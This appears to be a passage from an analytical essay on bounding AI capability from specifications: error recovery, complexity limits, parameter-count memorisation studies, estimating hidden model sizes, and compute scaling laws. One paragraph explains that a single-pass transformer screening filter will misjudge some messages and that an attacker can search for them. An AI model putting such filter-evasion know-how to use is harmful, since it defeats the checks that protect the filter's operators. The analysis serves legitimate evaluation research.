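A small change to the formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and that a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability r. After many tokens, the chance of being on the right track settles at:

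r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 as before and an invented recovery rate of r = 0.1, this is about 91%, and it stays there however long the output gets. With r = 0, it falls to zero, as LeCun predicts. The result therefore depends on how often models recover from mistakes, which can't be determined by algebra.

Current systems can produce very long outputs that are correct. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, solving 372 major open problems in mathematics. Some came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In November OpenAI published a 592-module Lean proof about the speed of matrix multiplication. The proof-auditing site Go Check Yourself rebuilt it for *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), and it passed two different checkers. If each module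 had carried a 1% chance of an unfixable error, the proof would have had about a 0.3% chance of passing. With a 1% chance per token, it would have been far less likely to pass.

These successes are selected, and long outputs may still fail often. Fortnow notes that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. An AI system writing in Lean can also run the checker, see which steps fail and rewrite them, so it can recover from errors much more easily than in an essay. Still, these long outputs succeeded, which contradicts LeCun's argument that long outputs must fail. An outsider also could not use the formula to bound a particular model, because no published specification gives e or r.

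### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

The transformer theorems rule out only solutions that are right on every input. For example, if P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, no transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can correctly decide, for every logical formula, whether some combination of true and false values satisfies it. The same limit applies to any program that runs in polynomial time, so it is not specific to transformers. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that P ≠ NP is also compatible with solvers and neural networks that work well on the cases people care about.

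The weaknesses people notice in models are often not proven limits. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observed that machine learning seemed to fail at multiplying large numbers, but multiplication is in TC⁰, so the single-pass theorem never excluded it. Fortnow also thought that AI was a long way from filling in the details of informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits failing to imagine that within five years AI would also find the proofs themselves.

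An outsider applying the single-pass theorem must also know that the system answers in a single pass. Developers of closed models rarely publish enough about the architecture to rule out looped layers, and many systems reason in text that users never see. A model with a programming tool can also run a long calculation on an ordinary computer. The theorems limit only what a model can calculate. The number of facts it can store has a separate limit, which depends on its number of parameters.

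The single-pass limit matters most where a system gives one quick answer and someone else chooses the input. For example, a company might screen messages with a small transformer that returns "allow" or "block" after a single pass. If the right decision depends on following a long series of steps, and TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, the filter will get some messages wrong however well the company trains it. An attacker can search for these messages, even if ordinary users never send one.

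## What does the number of parameters rule out?

A model's parameter count limits how much information it can hold. If each parameter takes up b bits, a model with N parameters has at most 2^(bN) possible settings. Suppose a developer wants to be able to train the model to recite any one of 2^B possible lists of random facts. Each list needs a different setting of the parameters, so b × N must be at least B. Like the XOR proof, this applies to every training method.

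The argument works only for facts that nobody could know in advance. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) points out that one fixed set of facts has no minimum model size, because a developer could write those facts into the architecture.

### How much trained models store

Developers usually train models with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, but trained models store far fewer than 16 bits of facts per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the amount using invented people, each with a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so one person's details contain log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 47.6 bits.

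The researchers turned the details into short English biographies with varied wording. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct details, ignoring the surrounding words, and used it to calculate the minimum number of bits the model must have stored. The best models reached 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The models could also use what they had stored to answer questions, so they had done more than memorize the sentences.

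The figure of 2 bits depends on thorough training. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. When the training data also contained seven junk tokens for every useful one, still with 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages limited the drop to a factor of two. Quantizing the trained models to 8 bits per parameter barely reduced their capacity, but quantizing to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

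Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure from data with no meaning. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704 bits. A model that has memorised a sequence can predict it, so a compression program that uses the model's predictions needs fewer bits to store it. The researchers counted the bits saved across the dataset as the amount memorised.

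As the dataset grew, the amount the models memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no storage capacity.

The constant varies with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the design of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. All these numbers come from models far smaller than today's leading ones. They also reflect ordinary training, and a better method might get a model to store more, so Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds on capacity.

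### A model with a billion parameters

The table below applies these results to a model with 1 billion parameters. It counts the details in each biography but not the names.

| Basis for the estimate | Bits per parameter | Total | Biographies of 47.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts met 100 times in training | 1 | 1 billion bits | 21 million |
| Facts met 1,000 times in training | 2 | 2 billion bits | 42 million |
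| Random tokens | 3.6 | 3.6 billion bits | 76 million |
| Mathematical limit for 16-bit parameters | 16 | 16 billion bits | 336 million |

Only the last row is a proven upper bound. Suppose someone claims that a 1-billion-parameter model has memorised a directory of 200 million random ten-digit phone numbers. Each number carries log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33.2 bits, so the directory contains about 6.6 billion bits. If the model's file uses 4 bits per parameter, it holds only 4 billion bits, so the claim is false. If the file uses 16 bits per parameter, the claim is mathematically possible, but the model would have to store about 6.6 bits per parameter, nearly twice what Morris and colleagues measured.

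These limits apply to the total number of facts, so they can't show that a model lacks a particular one. A few pages of dangerous instructions would take up a tiny fraction of even a small model's capacity. The limits also matter little for large models. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. If a model a hundred times larger doesn't know something, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

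### The Densing Law

Parameter count is a much less stable guide to benchmark scores. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as:

density = (parameters a reference model would need for the same score) / (parameters the model has)

A model with 2 billion parameters that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues calculated densities for 29 open models from their scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density to date doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B was released in February 2024, four months after Mistral-7B, and roughly matched it with 35% of the parameters.

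A later version of the study covered 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 2^(12/3.5), or about 11, in a year. If a model needed at least 7 billion parameters to reach some score one January, about 650 million would be enough the next January.

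The exact rate is doubtful. The reference models had only 5 million to 800 million parameters, so Xiao and colleagues had to extrapolate to much larger sizes. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence call the result suspicious, partly because of this extrapolation and partly because developers may have used more compute to train small models. The second objection matters less to someone who knows only a model's size, because an old minimum size for a given score no longer holds whether small models improved through better methods or longer training.

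### Why facts take more room than skills

Random facts can't be worked out from one another, so each one needs its own space. A skill can be much more compact. For example, a model could memorise the answers to all 810,000 additions of two three-digit numbers, or it could learn to add column by column and carry, which takes far less space and works for numbers of any length.

Morris and colleagues saw something like this shift when they trained models on real text. While a dataset was small enough to fit, the models memorised it. Once the dataset outgrew their capacity, they stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting text they had never seen. The researchers suggest that a model at capacity has to save space by using what different passages have in common.

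The mathematical storage limit covers skills too, since a model's parameters have to encode whatever procedure it uses. But nobody knows the length of the shortest procedure for, say, proving theorems, so nobody can calculate how small a theorem-proving model could be.

Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, tested the difference with Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a benchmark of 1,400 questions, many about obscure facts such as the year a small museum opened. Li checked whether newer models scored higher than older ones of the same size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the Densing Law applied to such facts, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about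 2 points a month.

Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the test of obscure facts on an earlier version of the data, adjusting for developer and model family, and got the same result. They object only to the claim that the result falsifies the Densing Law, which was never meant to cover this kind of recall. The two findings are compatible because developers have learned to get more reasoning out of each parameter, but apparently not more facts.

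Even the limit on facts applies only to what is stored in the parameters. A small model that can search the web or a local file can answer questions about far more than it has stored. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words. At six bytes a word, that is 27 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. An outsider therefore has to know what a system can look up, as well as how many parameters it has, to rule out its answering a factual question.

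### Estimating a hidden parameter count from factual recall

If size limits how many facts a model can recall, testing its recall should give some indication of its size. Bojie Li designed the benchmark mainly to estimate the parameter counts that closed developers withhold.

The questions come in seven tiers of 200, from the capital of Portugal to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. A question's tier depends on which of six increasingly capable models can answer it. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. A model's overall score is the average of its accuracy in each tier.

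Bojie Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + constant

Every tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). An analyst can use the same fit to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. Small errors in accuracy become large errors in size, because a 5-point error changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(0.05/0.159), or about two.

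To test the method, Bojie Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below the estimate.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. That makes sense if models store facts across all their experts. Benjamin and Lawrence think the gap in R² is partly an artefact, since most of the active counts fall within a narrow range. They still agree with the conclusion, because a model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as a model of that size without experts. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same in a controlled experiment. Their models with 32 experts used under 9% of their parameters at a time but stored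 only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size. An analyst therefore needs the active count to estimate training compute and the total count to estimate factual capacity.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, the first version of Bojie Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two main problems.

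The first problem was in the scoring. A wrong answer cost a point, so a small model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. The paper stated that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This made small models look better and flattened the line that relates accuracy to size. With the scores raised to zero, a ten-point lead in accuracy implied a model 4.8 times larger, compared with only 2.3 times larger when they were left negative.

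Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. One question was which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Several computer scientists in the benchmark shared their names with others in the field.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence take the sixfold drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices, and they don't offer the new figure as the true size. Bojie Li accepted that the first version of the paper was premature and should have given a range, and later revised it.

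| | First version | Benjamin and Lawrence's correction | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong answer | 1 point, but no tier below zero | 1 point | None |
| Questions used | 1,400 | 1,269 | 1,311 |
| 90% interval, each way | Factor of 3.0 | Factor of 5.7 | Factor of 3.2 |
| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

The revision resolves the mismatch between paper and code, since no score can be negative if wrong answers are not penalized. It removes 89 doubtful questions, compares several scoring rules and reports ranges. The range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, which includes both earlier figures.

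The revised estimates are still sensitive to scoring. A small model that guesses badly still can't score below zero, so the line is nearly as flat as in the first version, and a ten-point lead implies a model 4.3 times larger. In Bojie Li's own comparison, other penalties for wrong answers would change estimates by a factor of two to three, depending on the developer. Very few open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the line rests on little data in the range where the largest closed models would fall.

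The new scoring also makes cautious models look small, because declining to answer now counts the same as not knowing. The revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, compared with about 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning. Bojie Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 refusing more often, and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

A parameter count estimated from a model's factual recall can't be used to bound that recall, but it may help with other questions, such as whether the model could fit on a stolen laptop.

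### Lower bounds from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tries only to establish a model's minimum size. The method uses texts that almost every developer's training data must include, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. If these texts appear about equally often in every model's training data, differences in how well models have memorized them should mostly reflect size.

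Nikolić took fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 such texts and asked each model for the next word. Nikolić also used four obscure recent texts to measure how well each model could guess without having memorised anything. The full test takes 123,000 prompts per model and produces 444 accuracy figures, which a standard statistical method reduces to a single score. Nikolić then fitted a curve relating this score to size in 19 open models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size.

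Nikolić then calculates a minimum size for a new model in two ways and uses the higher result. The first is half the curve's estimate, to allow for that factor of two. The second is the size of the largest model, among the 19 known ones, that the new model clearly outperforms.

The method gave correct lower bounds for all 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size on which it was tested, though the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Halving the curve's estimate was necessary in at least one case, since the curve put a 176-billion-parameter model at 302 billion. The 16 correct bounds are encouraging, but a method that failed 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all of them right.

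Nikolić's lower bounds for closed models are compatible with Bojie Li's estimates but much lower. Nikolić puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 433 billion parameters or more, while Li's range for it with extended reasoning is 503 billion to 5.1 trillion. For GPT-5.4, Nikolić's bound is 111 billion and Li's range is 334 billion to 3.4 trillion. Comparison with known models cannot give a bound above 405 billion, because Nikolić had no larger model to compare with.

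Most of the method's possible errors make a model look smaller than it is. For example, a developer might train a model to stop reciting books, or specialise it so heavily in programming that it forgets them. The estimate would still hold as a lower bound on the model's size. A model that reasons before it answers could look larger than it is, so Nikolić tested only models whose reasoning could be switched off.

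### Estimates from price and speed

Outsiders can also estimate size from how fast a service produces text and what it costs. To generate a token, the chips normally have to read every active parameter from memory, so for a single user:

active parameters ≤ bytes read per second / (bytes per parameter × tokens per second)

Suppose a server can read 20 trillion bytes per second, each parameter takes one byte, and a user receives 100 tokens per second. The model can then have at most 200 billion active parameters. But outsiders rarely know the hardware or the number format. Developers can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass. Each reading of the parameters then produces more than one token, so the true size may exceed the calculated limit.

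Price is a less precise guide. A server can process many users' requests with each reading of the parameters, which lowers the cost per token by an amount outsiders can't see. The company then adds a profit margin, or sells at a loss to win customers. Benjamin and Lawrence report that Bojie Li thought estimates from price and speed could be off by more than a factor of two. The revised paper reports that its own range is even wider.

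A model's speed depends on how many parameters it reads for each token, while its factual recall depends on how many it has in total. DeepSeek-V3 reads 37 billion parameters for each token but can store facts in all 671 billion, so it can be much faster than one would expect from how much it knows. An outsider who measures both speed and recall may be able to tell that a closed model is a mixture of experts.

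Factual recall can also reveal a false specification. If a company describes its assistant as an 8-billion-parameter model that works offline, but the assistant recalls as many obscure facts as a model fifty times larger, the description is probably wrong. The assistant may be looking up the answers, or a larger model may be producing them.

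## What does training compute rule out?

Upper bounds on capability from training compute are empirical. Each bound is a score that almost none of the models tested so far with that much compute have exceeded. A short proof shows how parameter count limits what a model can store, but there is no such proof for training compute, because someone could in principle guess a strong model's parameters without any training. Compute is still a natural specification to use because it reflects both a model's size and the amount of data it learned from.

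### From compute to loss, and from loss to scores

Forecasts of test scores often have two steps. The first uses a model's training compute to predict its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it wasn't trained on. The second uses the loss to predict the model's score on a task.

The first step relies on a power law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

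L(C) = h + c / C^γ

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and h is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit h, c and γ to small training runs, then extend the curve to larger ones. If γ were 0.05, a value made up for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the loss above h.

This step works well when the training recipe stays the same. *Skaling* (2026) tested formulas that treat parameters and training tokens as separate inputs, fitting them to low-compute training runs and using them to predict the loss of 112 high-compute runs. The paper's own formula had an average error of 0.6%, and the widely used Chinchilla formula had an error of about 2.3%.

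The second step is weaker. Scores usually follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat near chance, rises steeply and levels off near the maximum. If every model available for fitting is on the first flat stretch, their scores provide almost no information about where the rise begins.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) shows how inaccurate such forecasts can be. In Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, the largest model solved 25.9% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. A sigmoid fitted directly to the scores of models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP gave a forecast 13 percentage points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the largest model's compute, reduced the error by only one point.

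Predicting the loss first, and then the score from the loss, did not help. The forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points because almost all the smaller models had failed the test. The researchers then added eleven stronger models from elsewhere to determine the shape of the curve relating loss to score. The curve now fitted well, but the largest Delphi model was close to its steepest part, where a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the score. Using these forecasts as upper bounds would have ruled out something the model could do.

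Predictions can also be too high. A standard curve extrapolated from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly all the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, but it solved 12%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier by a controlled amount, so that even small models score above zero. They either show the model part of a worked solution or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. They then fit one curve that relates score to both compute and the amount of help, and use it to predict the score with no help. With the second kind of help, they forecast the largest Delphi model's score to within 3 points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP.

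This method needs a series of small models built to the same recipe, preferably several at each compute level. When the researchers used only one training run at most levels, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. A developer can train such a series before a large run, but an outsider rarely has one.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that performance on a task stays at chance until a model reaches a certain scale, and then rises well above chance. If many abilities behave this way, we can't use tests of small models to predict what larger ones will do.

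Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and only an exact match counts. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, scores about 0.1%. At 70% per token it scores about 3%, and at 90% it scores about 35%. The score appears to jump even though per-token accuracy improves steadily.

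According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous measures smooth out some jumps in performance, but others remain. For example, training the same model from different random starting points can produce two distinct groups of results instead of a gradual spread.

For someone setting an upper bound, the shape of the curve matters more than the cause of the jump. Someone who wants working code or a correct proof needs the whole answer to be right, so the pass-or-fail score is often the relevant one. That score can stay near zero over a wide range of compute and then climb quickly, even if a smoother measure would have shown progress earlier.

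### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple trend as pretraining loss fell. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39%) met this criterion. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to reveal a clear trend, or showed no trend.

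A task's trend could also change with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't a general rate. It also includes sudden jumps as failures, although a sigmoid might fit some of them well once enough models have reached the steep part of the curve. Still, it shows that a curve that fits one test may not fit another.

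Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by skipping the loss and keeping the recipe fixed. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, always with 20 training tokens per parameter in the main experiment, and fitted this formula to scores on 12 benchmarks:

−log Q = A / C^α

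Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, an invented value. With ten times as much compute, −log Q shrinks by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, and the score rises to about 65%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on GSM8K, was 5.6. They argue that the two-step method does worse because the errors of both steps compound.

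These results contradict Lourie and colleagues less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues held the recipe constant, forecast only a short distance ahead, and left out results within 5 points of chance when fitting the curve. Compute predicts scores well under those conditions, but an outsider assessing a new model usually can't meet any of them.

### Differences between model families

Ruan and colleagues asked whether a single law could cover models from different developers. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models in 21 families (sets of models of different sizes built in much the same way, such as Llama 2). They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation,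 and they treated it as a measure of general ability.

Within each family whose compute they knew, this measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9:

S = θ × log C + ν

S is general ability, and θ and ν are constants that differ between families. Within a family, each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same amount of ability, but one family may reach a given level with far less compute than another. Ruan and colleagues describe this as a difference in how efficiently families turn compute into ability.

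An outsider who knows the compute and scores of two or three models in a family can draw the family's line and estimate the score of a larger model. For an unfamiliar family, both constants are unknown. Suppose that one developer's models reach some level at 10²³ FLOP and another's reach it at 10²⁴. A third developer's model, trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, might be above or below that level. To rule the level out, the outsider would have to allow for the third family being as efficient as the best known family, or more so.

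There is some evidence that model families differ less in how quickly capability rises with compute than in where they start. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that in both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the relationship looked the same in both. If that holds more widely, testing one member of a new family might be enough to place the whole line, but two families are too few to rely on.

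Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using only weaker models to fit the law. They worked from GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks because OpenAI had not published its compute. Their method is useful for predicting one measurement from others, but it doesn't help someone who has only specifications.

### Capability boundaries

An outsider who wants an upper bound needs to know how high the best models with a given amount of compute have scored, not what a typical model would score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) answer this question in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using results from about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves.

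Most of the models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. Many are popular base models that other people have trained further. The analysis assigns each model the pretraining compute of its base model, so the hundreds of versions of Llama 3 8B all have the same value. Their scores vary widely because some people are much better at post-training than others.

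For each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues estimate a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed (the 0.98 quantile). They use quantile regression, which, unlike ordinary curve fitting, penalises errors more when a model scores above the curve than when it scores below. The penalty is 0.98 × r for a score r points above the curve and 0.02 × r for a score r points below, so a model 10 points above counts 49 times as much as one 10 points below.

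This raises the curve until 2% of the models are above it and 98% are below. At that point, raising the curve slightly more would reduce the total penalty by 0.98 units for every model above it and add 0.02 units for every model below, so the two effects cancel out. An ordinary fit, which penalises errors in both directions equally, would run through the middle of the scores and show what a typical model achieves.

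The boundary has the shape of a sigmoid:

q(z) = y₀ + H × σ(a + βz), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here z is log₁₀ of pretraining compute, so 10²⁴ FLOP gives z = 24. The curve starts at y₀, which can allow for guessing, and levels off at y₀ + H. The constant β sets how steeply the curve rises and can't be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary. The curve is halfway up at z = −a/β.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundaries are:

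| Benchmark | Main skill tested | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

An analyst could use the last row to argue that a model with 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining is unlikely to score above 42% on GPQA. The bound applies to the leaderboard's way of running the test. A different prompt, a tool or more time to reason might give a higher score.

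Zhang and colleagues checked how much compute helps predict the boundary by comparing the sigmoid with a flat line, which gives every model the same boundary. They fitted both to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. Within groups of models with similar compute, the share below the boundary differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for the flat line.

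That is a modest gain for a specification that several laws use to set their thresholds. But the measure understates the value of compute for small models. A flat line far above every small model's score covers 100% of them, which counts as an error of only 2 points, even though the line is useless as a bound on those models. The penalty used for fitting also depends on how far scores lie from the curve, and by that penalty the sigmoid did about 21% better than the flat line on later models.

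Comparing the periods also shows whether a boundary still holds for newer models. The first period ended in June 2024, and the other three covered successive quarters up to March 2025. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more new models than intended exceeded the earliest boundary.

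A difference of 2 points could mean that twice as many models exceed the boundary, 4% instead of 2%. The test is also easier than it looks because neighbouring periods share many base models, such as Llama 3 8B, versions of which appear more than a hundred times in every period. A stronger test uses about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026, some of them from new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old boundaries still held for the best of these models on most tasks, with the main exceptions again on MATH Level 5.

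In a separate analysis of model size, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the table gives 54% for that amount of compute. The 94% and 54% come from different fits, so the comparison is rough, but an analyst shouldn't use the 54% to rule anything out today.

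Post-training probably explains much of the difference between tasks. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training adds little there. They start far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so better post-training can raise those scores without any change in pretraining compute. This fits the evidence that developers have learned to get more reasoning, but not more facts, out of each parameter.

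Compute also predicted mathematics scores poorly when Zhang and colleagues applied their method to leading models, many of them closed. Scores on GPQA Diamond clearly rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME did not.

### Why the boundary is not a ceiling

A boundary is designed so that about 2% of the models used to fit it score higher, or about 100 models out of 5,000.

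Zhang and colleagues had good reasons not to use the highest score instead. The maximum tends to rise as more models are tested, even if training methods don't improve. It also depends on a single result, which may be misleading. One model in their data, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best version of the same small base model scored 36%. The name suggests that its maker was aiming at benchmarks, and the model may have been trained on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

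A boundary on what developers can reliably achieve with a given compute budget doesn't rule out an exceptional model, and one such model may be enough to cause harm. If 50 teams each build a model with the same compute, and each model has an independent 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The boundary also depends on who submits models. Suppose that half the models in a collection are careless experiments that score far below the boundary. The 2% of models above it then all come from serious developers, so a serious developer's model has a 4% chance of exceeding it. Large companies with private data and big post-training budgets may build better models than almost anyone on a public leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an underrepresented type of model could lie above their estimate.

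### How better methods age a bound

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better architectures, training methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. If the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of g each year, then a model trained today with compute C should be compared with an older one that had:

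C × g^t

Here t is the age of the bound in years. On Zhang and colleagues' curves, this means adding t × log₁₀(g) to z before reading off the boundary.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60. The low end comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covered 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That gives a g of about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

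The high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some gains from post-training. For each level of ability, the paper fits a line to the compute over time of models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a g of 16, and a weighted average gives about 60. Such lines are often fitted to only a handful of models.

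Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with another difficulty, which is that most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. They fitted a model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Each AI model has one ability value, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. Two models with no benchmarks in common can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The researchers used the ability values to estimate how quickly compute requirements had fallen. Their main method gives a g of about 6, according to a table in Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

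In the same essay, Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50. Ho warns that the data are poor and that the guess might change from day to day. The table below applies this estimate to a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Age of the bound | Read at, if g = 2 | Read at, if g = 10 | Read at, if g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
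| 1 year | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

The calculation also works in reverse. If the 54% boundary on MATH Level 5 at 10²⁴ FLOP is a year old and g is 10, the boundary now applies to models with 10²³ FLOP. The ends of Ho's range for g give 2 × 10²² and 5 × 10²³ FLOP. These differ by a factor of 25, which is already larger than the uncertainty in one of Epoch AI's "confident" compute estimates. After two years, they differ by a factor of 625.

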